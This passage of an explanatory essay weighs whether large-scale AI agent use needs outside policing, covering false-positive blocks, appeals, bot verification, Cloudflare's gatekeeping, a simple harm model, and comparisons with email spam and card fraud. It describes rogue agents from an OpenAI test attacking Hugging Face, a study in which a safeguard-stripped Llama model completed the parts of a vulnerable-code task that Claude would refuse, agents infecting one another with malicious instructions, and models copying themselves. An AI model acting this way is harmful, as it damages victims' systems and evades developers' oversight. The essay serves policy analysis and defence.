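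Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test a model before an attack, and to pick one they can run themselves.

Classifiers wrongly block investigators as well as professional security testers, and an average false-positive rate can hide this. A classifier might wrongly block one ordinary request in a thousand but nearly every request from an investigator.

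Hugging Face also complained that safeguards hindered its defenders while no usage policy restrained the attacker. It did not yet know that the agents came from a test in which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. The case shows that safeguards can hinder defenders, but it is therefore poor evidence of how easily criminals get around them. Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures".

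Model providers can respond by loosening restrictions for verified security staff, as OpenAI had begun to do with Trusted Access for Cyber. That helps only staff who apply before they need the access or whom the provider can approve within hours. A large company may also be able to run a strong open-weight model on its own hardware, but a small business under attack often can't. It would need an emergency contact at the provider who could check its story and lift the block. An attacker might try to use the same contact, so the provider could limit the access to a few days and monitor it closely.

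### What appeals can and cannot reveal

An operator can correct a wrong suspension only if it learns about the mistake. The misuse reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish leave out how many honest customers the companies suspended. Counts of successful appeals would help but can be misleading.

Suppose a model provider closes 10,000 accounts, 600 of the owners appeal, and the provider restores 300 accounts. It might claim an error rate of 3 percent, but if every owner who didn't appeal was also innocent, the true rate would be 97 percent. Many honest people may not bother to appeal, while a fraudster with a good story may win. The provider could get a much better estimate by having reviewers recheck a random sample of the closed accounts. If they checked 400 and found 40 mistakes, the estimate would be 10 percent, with a margin of about 3 percentage points. This assumes the reviewers judge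 correctly.

People whose agents are blocked at a website may never appeal. Ginzburg points out that frustrated human customers call or write, but a blocked agent finishes the task elsewhere. The shop doesn't see the lost sale, and the customer may never learn that the shop was an option. Amazon's message to Muse users told them why the agent had failed, but someone whose agent fails Walmart's check for human visitors may assume that the agent is broken.

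An appeal has to be fast to be useful, especially when a business runs all its agents through one account. If those agents answer 500 customer questions a day, a three-day appeal leaves 1,500 questions for somebody else to answer. The provider could restore low-risk work while it investigates the rest. According to TechRadar, banks are preparing to shut compromised accounts quickly and restore them after an incident. The same preparation would help customers whose accounts they close by mistake.

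Operators have good reason to keep their exact detection signals secret, but that doesn't justify giving a suspended customer no explanation. A provider could tell the customer that it suspects a stolen key or prohibited cyber activity and ask for evidence. A second reviewer could see the signals and judge whether the customer's answer accounts for them. The customer should also be able to reach that reviewer without using the suspended account.

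### Watching every customer to find the agents

The search for hidden agents affects people who don't use them. Ginzburg explains that banks look for agents by examining each visitor's internet address, device and browser, along with where the visitor clicks, how long they look at something and where they pause. A bank has to monitor every visitor this way because it doesn't yet know which sessions are run by agents.

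Banks can argue that they already monitor logins for fraud and the same signals protect customers from thieves. This is a good reason to use the signals, but not to keep them indefinitely or use them for advertising. Customers who have a tremor or use a screen reader may also move through a page unusually and trigger more checks than other people.

Identity schemes could reduce this monitoring, but they raise privacy problems of their own, such as the persistent identifiers in Trusted Agent Delegation. Cloudflare announced an alternative, Private Access Control Tokens, with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A website that already knows a person, for example from a login or past purchases, issues a token. The person's agent can present it to another website, which learns that somebody vouches for the visitor but not who the visitor is.

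A shop where the consultant has bought for years could provide a token vouching for the consultant when the agent visits an unfamiliar hotel's website. The hotel could then let the agent in without asking for a name until the agent books. The token wouldn't prove that the consultant asked for that hotel, and it would help less if the consultant had no history with any participating website.

### Small developers and people without documents

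Large companies can often negotiate access to websites for their agents. Meta, for example, has arranged for Muse to shop at Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. A student who writes an agent lacks that bargaining power and may not be able to pay for access to a site like Yelp. Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default, and since July 2026 even a verified bot is admitted only if the website allows its category.

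Cloudflare replies that it is making verification more open and transparent. Lee and Becker also propose "transitive trust" for agents that run on somebody else's platform. The platform would add the developer's name to each request, so a website could admit that developer without trusting everyone else on the platform. This would help a small developer only if the website recognises the name or trusts the platform to have checked it.

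Lee and Becker acknowledge that this trust may not extend beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable". For small sources of traffic, they suggest anonymous limits on requests, which is MOLE's approach. That wouldn't suit a bank, which has to know whose account it is opening.

Document checks also exclude some honest users. A refugee who has lost a passport, or an adult who has never had official papers, can't pass a check that requires a government-issued document. These people may not appear in a false-positive rate, because they never got an account and nobody flagged them as malicious.

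Operators can answer that they ask for documents only where the danger is greater, and this is largely true of model APIs today. Where checks are stricter, an employer or university could vouch for a person and accept some responsibility for what they do. But an independent researcher without papers would have no institution to vouch for them. A provider could offer such a person a short interview and an account with low limits. This would cost more per customer but should be affordable if few people need it.

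### The power of a few gatekeepers

A company that screens visitors for many websites can reduce the work of policing, since a small hotel doesn't have to assess every agent itself, but the company also gains considerable power. More than 20 percent of web domains use Cloudflare, and Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across them "a deterrent with teeth". Losing that status gives an abusive agent a strong reason to improve, but if Cloudflare makes a mistake, an honest agent could lose access to many websites at once.

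Cloudflare's defaults also matter, because many site owners never change them. Its default rule for pages with ads can spread a commercial judgement through a tool that people also use for security. Cloudflare reasons that an owner who displays ads wants people to see the page. That is probably true of most of them, but some would gladly accept an agent that brought them a paying customer.

Cloudflare responds that site owners make the final decision. According to its *Block AI Bots*, they can block agents everywhere, block them only on pages with ads, or allow them. Cloudflare also treats search, training and agents separately, so an owner who won't supply training data can still admit shopping agents. Lee and Becker argue that this separation could weaken another set of gatekeepers, Google and other search companies, which have gained an advantage by using one crawler for both search and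 AI training. Cloudflare now blocks these mixed crawlers for owners who refuse training.

These choices protect website owners but do less for the people who make and use agents, because those people aren't Cloudflare's customers in this transaction. An owner who dislikes a default can change it in the settings, but a developer whose agent is caught by it has to persuade either Cloudflare or thousands of owners individually.

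## Whether large-scale agent use can be safe without such policing

Policing agents burdens legitimate users, which may be justified if agents can't be used safely at scale without it. Otherwise, operators should look for less burdensome ways to prevent the same harm. Whether policing is necessary depends on what "safely" and "at scale" mean, and on what kind of work the agents do.

### Versions of the claim

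Blycha and colleagues want a registry that ties every agent to an identified legal person, with software that checks the agent's authority before it acts. They make one of the strongest claims, calling such infrastructure "a precondition for the continued function" of any legal and economic system that people share with autonomous machines. But agents already write code and buy goods without such a registry, and courts and markets still work, so the claim can only be about agent use on a larger scale than today's. They are also arguing for their own design, and they list empirical validation among their open questions.

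Reid and colleagues say that as the systems grow, meaningful human oversight requires good governance of agents' interactions. This is easier to accept, but governance in their sense includes the limits an organisation sets on its own agents as well as policing by outside operators.

To test the claim that large-scale agent use needs outside policing to be safe, we have to specify the use. Such policing adds little if a company's agents sort its own documents and staff check the results. Reid and colleagues consulted businesses in mid-2026 and found that most agents either did internal work that people or software could check, or dealt with customers under tight restrictions. The claim is weakest for these uses and stronger for personal agents such as OpenClaw, which deal with strangers and which users can run without anyone's approval.

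The claim also needs a standard of safety. One is that agents cause no more harm per task than people doing the same work. A stricter one is that total harm doesn't rise as the number of agents grows. A third is that a catastrophe remains very unlikely, whatever happens to everyday losses.

The malicious skills that passed ClawHub's checks show that screening isn't sufficient for safety, but not that marketplaces could do without it. Widespread use of agents without mature policing shows only that such use is feasible. Showing that it is safe would require counting the harm, and the victims or the public learned of some 2026 incidents only months later.

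### What happens when agents multiply by 100

A simple model helps to compare policing with other ways of reducing harm:

Expected harm = number of agents × harmful acts attempted per agent × damage per act × share of acts not stopped

Suppose there are one million agents, and 1 percent of them each attempt one harmful act a year. If operators stop 90 percent of attempts and each successful act does $1,000 of damage, the expected harm is $1 million a year. The table shows what happens if the number of agents rises to 100 million.

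| Change | Harmful acts attempted per agent | Damage per act | Share stopped | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 0.01 | $1,000 | 90% | $100 million |
| Better policing only | 0.01 | $1,000 | 99.9% | $1 million |
| Better-behaved agents only | 0.0001 | $1,000 | 90% | $1 million |
| Harder targets only | 0.01 | $10 | 90% | $1 million |
| Some of each | 0.002 | $250 | 98% | $1 million |

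If only policing improves, the share of acts that get through must fall from one in ten to one in a thousand. But any of the other factors can provide the same hundredfold reduction, so the model gives no reason to think better policing is always necessary.

Holding total harm constant is also a demanding standard. If 100 times as many agents do 100 times as much useful work, stopping 90 percent of harmful acts keeps the harm per task the same. People accept a constant rate of harm from many technologies, provided the rate is low and somebody compensates the victims.

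Averages are less useful for judging the risk of catastrophes. Suppose one in every million attempts could do $1 billion of damage. With 100 million agents, there would be about one such attempt a year. Operators that stopped 90 percent of these attempts would still face roughly a 10 percent chance each year of a billion-dollar loss, and they would have too few cases to learn from.

#### Which reductions are realistic

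Three operators that each stop 90 percent of harmful acts can together stop 99.9 percent. This requires that every act has to get past all three and that their failures are unrelated, so that only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, gets through. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) rely on layers of this kind because they expect no single measure to be enough, and they note that the layers' failures need to be largely uncorrelated. An attack that deceives one operator may well deceive the next. If the first operator still stops 90 percent but the second and third each stop only half of what reaches them, the three together stop 97.5 percent.

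Current policing stops far fewer than 99.9 percent of attacks that use valid credentials. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, four checks together stopped only 67 percent of attacks by compromised agents.

Better-behaved models look more promising for rogue agents, since the setup of OpenAI's coding product cut attacks on out-of-scope systems by more than 99 percent in one test. That would supply the whole hundredfold reduction if rogue agents were the only problem. But suppose a fifth of harmful acts come from criminals who run their own modified models. Even if developers prevented 99 percent of the rest, total harm would fall by a factor of only about five:

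1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 4.8

Limiting the damage from agents can achieve as much as policing them. A cap of ten small machines would have cut the $6,531 cloud bill by more than 99 percent. But spending limits can't contain every harm. If an agent publishes a patient's records, for example, nobody can recall them.

A combination is therefore the most realistic. It would still include policing, especially against criminals, but operators wouldn't have to catch nearly everything.

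### The case that agents need outside policing

A victim who can't attribute an attack can repair its own systems, as Hugging Face did, but it can't get the agent stopped at its source or sue anyone. Even good defences may not be enough. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation that carefully vets its own agents can still be compromised through a tool registry or other shared service it doesn't control.

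Some people would rather hold whoever deploys a dangerous agent liable for the harm, which requires a court to know whose agent it was. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI had announced its own role in the intrusion, but a criminal would have no reason to come forward.

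Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, add that courts may struggle to assign liability even when the agent's owner is known. If neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or could reasonably have expected it, perhaps neither is liable. It may also be unclear how to divide responsibility when several agents contribute to the harm.

#### Harm that no single developer can see

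Developers usually test their models separately, but an attacker can combine them. Hammond and colleagues describe 2024 experiments by Jones and colleagues that paired a capable model, Claude 3 Opus, with a weaker one, Llama 2 70B, whose safeguards had been removed. Claude did the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task, and Llama did the parts that Claude would refuse. On a task that required generating vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, but together they succeeded 43 percent of the time.

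Both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the method doesn't depend on particular models. It also makes policing harder, because Anthropic would have seen only the harmless part of the work, and the attacker could run Llama, an open-weight model, privately. Detecting the misuse would require information from other operators, such as the service that the finished code attacked.

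Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that human-level general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. For example, one agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a coordinator combines the results into a financial report. Testing any one of these agents would not reveal what the group could do. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want operators to monitor which agents work together and to have automatic circuit breakers that slow or halt activity when it becomes dangerous.

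The simple harm model could also underestimate harm from group effects, because it adds up harm one agent at a time. If some harms depend on pairs of agents meeting, such as one agent infecting another with malicious instructions, multiplying the agents by 100 multiplies the possible pairs by about 10,000. To hold this harm constant through policing alone, operators that had been stopping 90 percent of it would have to stop 99.999 percent. The increase would probably be smaller, because most agents will never meet most others.

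Tomašev and colleagues say their framework is meant for a future network of closely connected agents, not for today's agents. The framework gives good reason to develop monitoring early, but it is weak evidence that current uses need it.

#### Why companies may provide too little

Hammond and colleagues also doubt that private companies will build enough of this protection without help. Companies have good reason to build protocols that let agents communicate, because these make agents more useful and bring in revenue. But monitoring and incident reporting mostly benefit others, so Hammond and colleagues think some government support may be justified.

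Competition can make large-scale agent use less safe. Tomašev and colleagues note that safety checks may make an agent slower and more expensive, which could lead customers to choose one with fewer checks. They propose certificates that would let safer agents charge more. The certificates would work only if customers valued them or marketplaces required them.

### The case against treating policing as a precondition

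Agents that run open-weight models on their owners' machines escape customer checks and model monitoring. Reid and colleagues find that these self-hosted agents also have nobody to issue them an identity, and that a commercial platform has no incentive to identify agents it doesn't control. Rules that reach only the agents of well-known companies would burden honest users while missing many of the most dangerous agents. Agents might soon be able to self-host without a human owner. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 post in which Anthropic's researchers warned that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

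This objection is weaker against policing by the services that agents visit. A self-hosted agent trying to steal from a bank still has to contact the bank, which can limit login attempts or hold a suspicious transfer without knowing which model the agent uses.

#### Resilience against every attacker

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that the main defences against misuse should be in the places attackers target. They give the example of phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into revealing a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, and also work against human criminals.

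Narayanan and Kapoor explain why model providers can't solve the problem alone, but they don't argue against policing in general. The company that filters the email is an infrastructure operator that detects and stops abuse on its own service. They oppose concentrating control among governments and a few model developers.

They also admit that the defences are incomplete. In their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they write that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. They want governments to fund AI-assisted security testing and rewards for people who report flaws. This could take years, and they concede the US government has been slow to invest in such measures. In the meantime, a small hospital may need its cloud and network providers to block attacks.

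#### The dangers of central control

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure. If many services depended on one model, an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit them all. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also expect that governments would have to keep adding restrictions to maintain the gap between the best closed models and open-weight ones, which are only months behind.

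A compulsory agent registry could create similar problems. If every bank and shop rejected unregistered agents, an error at the registry could stop thousands of legitimate agents at once, and a government could block a critic's agent by removing one entry. To reduce these dangers, Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that is independent of companies that make or use agents, with an operator that owes duties to a court or regulator. These safeguards would help in a country with strong courts but offer little protection where the government controls the courts.

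Narayanan and Kapoor ask for a stronger justification when an intervention restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic processes. Closing an account used to attack a bank does none of these. Requiring every hobbyist to register an agent before it can read a public web page does at least the first two, so it would need a much better justification.

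### Requiring policing for high-stakes actions first

A middle position is that policing should be in place before agents take dangerous or irreversible actions, but low-stakes uses can go ahead without it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) predicts that such decisions will differ by sector. Agents in higher-risk sectors may have to be tested in an isolated environment first, while those in low-risk sectors may not need this.

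Classifying whole sectors would be too crude, though. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that risks can vary more within a sector than between sectors. An insurer might use AI to read scanned forms or to reject claims, for example. The requirement should therefore depend on the action:

| Agent's action | Reasonable requirement before wide use |
|---|---|
| Reading a public web page | Limits on the number of requests |
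| Buying a cheap item that the customer can return | A spending limit and a way to dispute the payment |
| Transferring savings | Proof of the customer's authority, confirmation outside the agent's control, and monitoring |
| Changing the settings of a power grid | An approved agent, a named human supervisor, and a tested way to stop it |

Tomašev and colleagues would similarly let only certified agents request high-stakes actions. They also propose that an agent's owner deposit money before the agent takes on consequential work. The owner would lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. A deposit could compensate a victim quickly, but large companies could afford it more easily than small ones, and the overseer would need protection from manipulation.

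Some of the technology for this approach already exists. In September 2026, NVIDIA introduced a platform that confines agents to isolated environments and uses separate hardware to quarantine any that try to leave. Blycha and colleagues report that several American energy companies are working with the platform's technologies. A regulator could require those companies' systems to refuse any agent without a valid registration, without requiring shopping agents to register.

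The legal basis is less developed. Blycha and colleagues find that no digital identity framework now in force covers AI agents, although Vietnam has drafted a law that would extend electronic identity to software and Estonia is testing identity codes for agents. A bank can still require proof of a customer's authority under its own rules, but it would have to decide for itself whose proof to accept.

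Small actions can also add up to a large harm. A million fraudulent $20 purchases, for example, would cost $20 million. Operators would therefore need to limit totals as well as individual actions, and to tell when one person controls many agents.

An organisation can also avoid high-stakes actions. Reid and colleagues describe customer-service agents that can only give standard answers or help a customer choose a product. Such an agent can safely deal with unidentified strangers because it can do little harm, but it is also much less useful.

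### Email authentication came after mass use

Email is a good test of the precondition claim because it grew very large before anyone could reliably verify a sender. The protocol that carries email between servers dates from 1982, and it let anyone put a bank's address in the "From" line. Hundreds of millions of people were using email by the time engineers introduced the main remedies:

- SPF, which became a published specification in 2006, lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its email.
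- DKIM, published in 2007, adds a cryptographic signature, much as Web Bot Auth does for agents' requests.
- DMARC, introduced in 2012, lets the owner tell receivers what to do with messages that fail these checks.

Email wasn't safe in 2009, when the security company MessageLabs estimated that nearly nine in ten messages were spam. Email remained usable largely because the companies that received it kept lists of abusive senders and filtered out most of the spam. This supports part of the claim that policing is a precondition, since people probably wouldn't have kept using email without filters. But the filters came after email had spread, and they worked even though spammers could run their own mail servers.

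In November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a California hosting company whose machines controlled large networks of hijacked computers that sent spam. Spam worldwide fell by roughly two-thirds almost overnight, but it recovered within months as the spammers moved elsewhere.

Email authentication spread slowly until large receivers began to require it. Google reported in 2013 that 91.4 percent of legitimate messages reaching Gmail came from authenticated senders, but it didn't require full authentication from bulk senders until February 2024. It then reported a 65 percent fall in unauthenticated messages. Personal agents may need similar pressure to identify themselves, since few do so now.

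The fall in unauthenticated messages, though, measures the adoption of authentication rather than the fraud it prevented. In 2024, American victims still reported to the FBI about $2.8 billion in losses from business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate colleagues or suppliers. Criminals can pass authentication checks by sending messages from a similar-looking domain or a hijacked account. Signed agent requests have the same weakness.

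Filtering is more likely to have reached the 99.9 percent in the harm model. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. In 2023 it said Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion messages a day, so a miss rate of 0.1 percent would still let through about 15 million a day. Reaching that rate also took decades of experience with repetitive messages that Gmail could compare across a vast number of users. An operator that sees a few unusual agent attacks a year can't learn as quickly.

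### Payment cards had some controls from the start

Card payments had more controls from the start because the damage was more obvious. A shop had to sign a contract before accepting cards, and staff telephoned for approval of larger purchases. But these controls were inadequate. In 1958, Bank of America mailed about 60,000 cards to people in Fresno, California, who hadn't asked for them. It had expected 4 percent of accounts to fall behind on payments, but 22 percent did, and criminals stole and misused cards. The bank officially lost more than $8.8 million on the launch.

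Better controls followed over several decades. In 1970, Congress banned unsolicited credit cards and limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Electronic approval of purchases began in 1973, and banks began using neural networks to detect fraud in the early 1990s.

The $50 limit on cardholders' liability for fraud suggests that victims can be protected without attribution, since cardholders didn't have to identify the thief to get their money back. Banks and shops bore most of the losses, which gave them a reason to invest in prevention. Much of this system already covers card misuse by agents. But the victims of an agent that breaks into a server have no comparable network to compensate them.

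The United Kingdom adopted a stronger check on card payments when it introduced chip cards, which required customers to enter a PIN instead of signing. Most shops had made the change by February 2006, according to APACS, the payment industry's trade body.

| Fraud on UK cards | 2004 | 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or stolen cards | £114.5m | £54.1m | −53% |
| Cards stolen in the post | £72.9m | £10.2m | −86% |
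| Counterfeit cards | £129.7m | £169.8m | +31% |
| Internet, phone and mail orders | £150.8m | £328.4m | +118% |
| Identity theft | £36.9m | £47.4m | +28% |
| Total | £504.8m | £609.9m | +21% |

The PIN check worked where it applied, since a thief with a stolen card usually didn't know the PIN. But total fraud rose. Criminals used copied cards in countries that hadn't introduced chips, and they bought more goods online, where nobody asked for a PIN. Some of the online increase came from the growth of internet shopping. Malicious agents could likewise move to smaller services if those services accept any agent while banks demand strong proof of authority.

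Card payments are quite safe when judged by the rate of fraud losses, but the total remains large. The Nilson Report, a trade publication, put worldwide losses in 2023 at about $33.8 billion on $51.9 trillion of payments, or roughly 6.5 cents per $100.

Both comparisons suggest that a technology can spread before its policing matures, if each failure does limited harm and operators have time to learn. Those conditions may not always hold for agents. A spam message or a fraudulent payment does fairly predictable harm, while a rogue agent with control of a live system could shut down a hospital.

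Researchers also disagree about how much time is available. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt advanced AI slowly, but acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for them. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Reid and colleagues warn that shared infrastructure, such as circuit breakers and monitoring across many services, is cheaper to build now and could become impossible to add once many agents depend on systems without it.

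Operators could gain some time by expanding access in stages. A bank could let agents make small transfers for a few thousand customers, measure the losses and wrongful blocks, and raise the limit only if both stay low. Bank of America, which issued 60,000 cards in Fresno, could have discovered most of its problems there with a few hundred.
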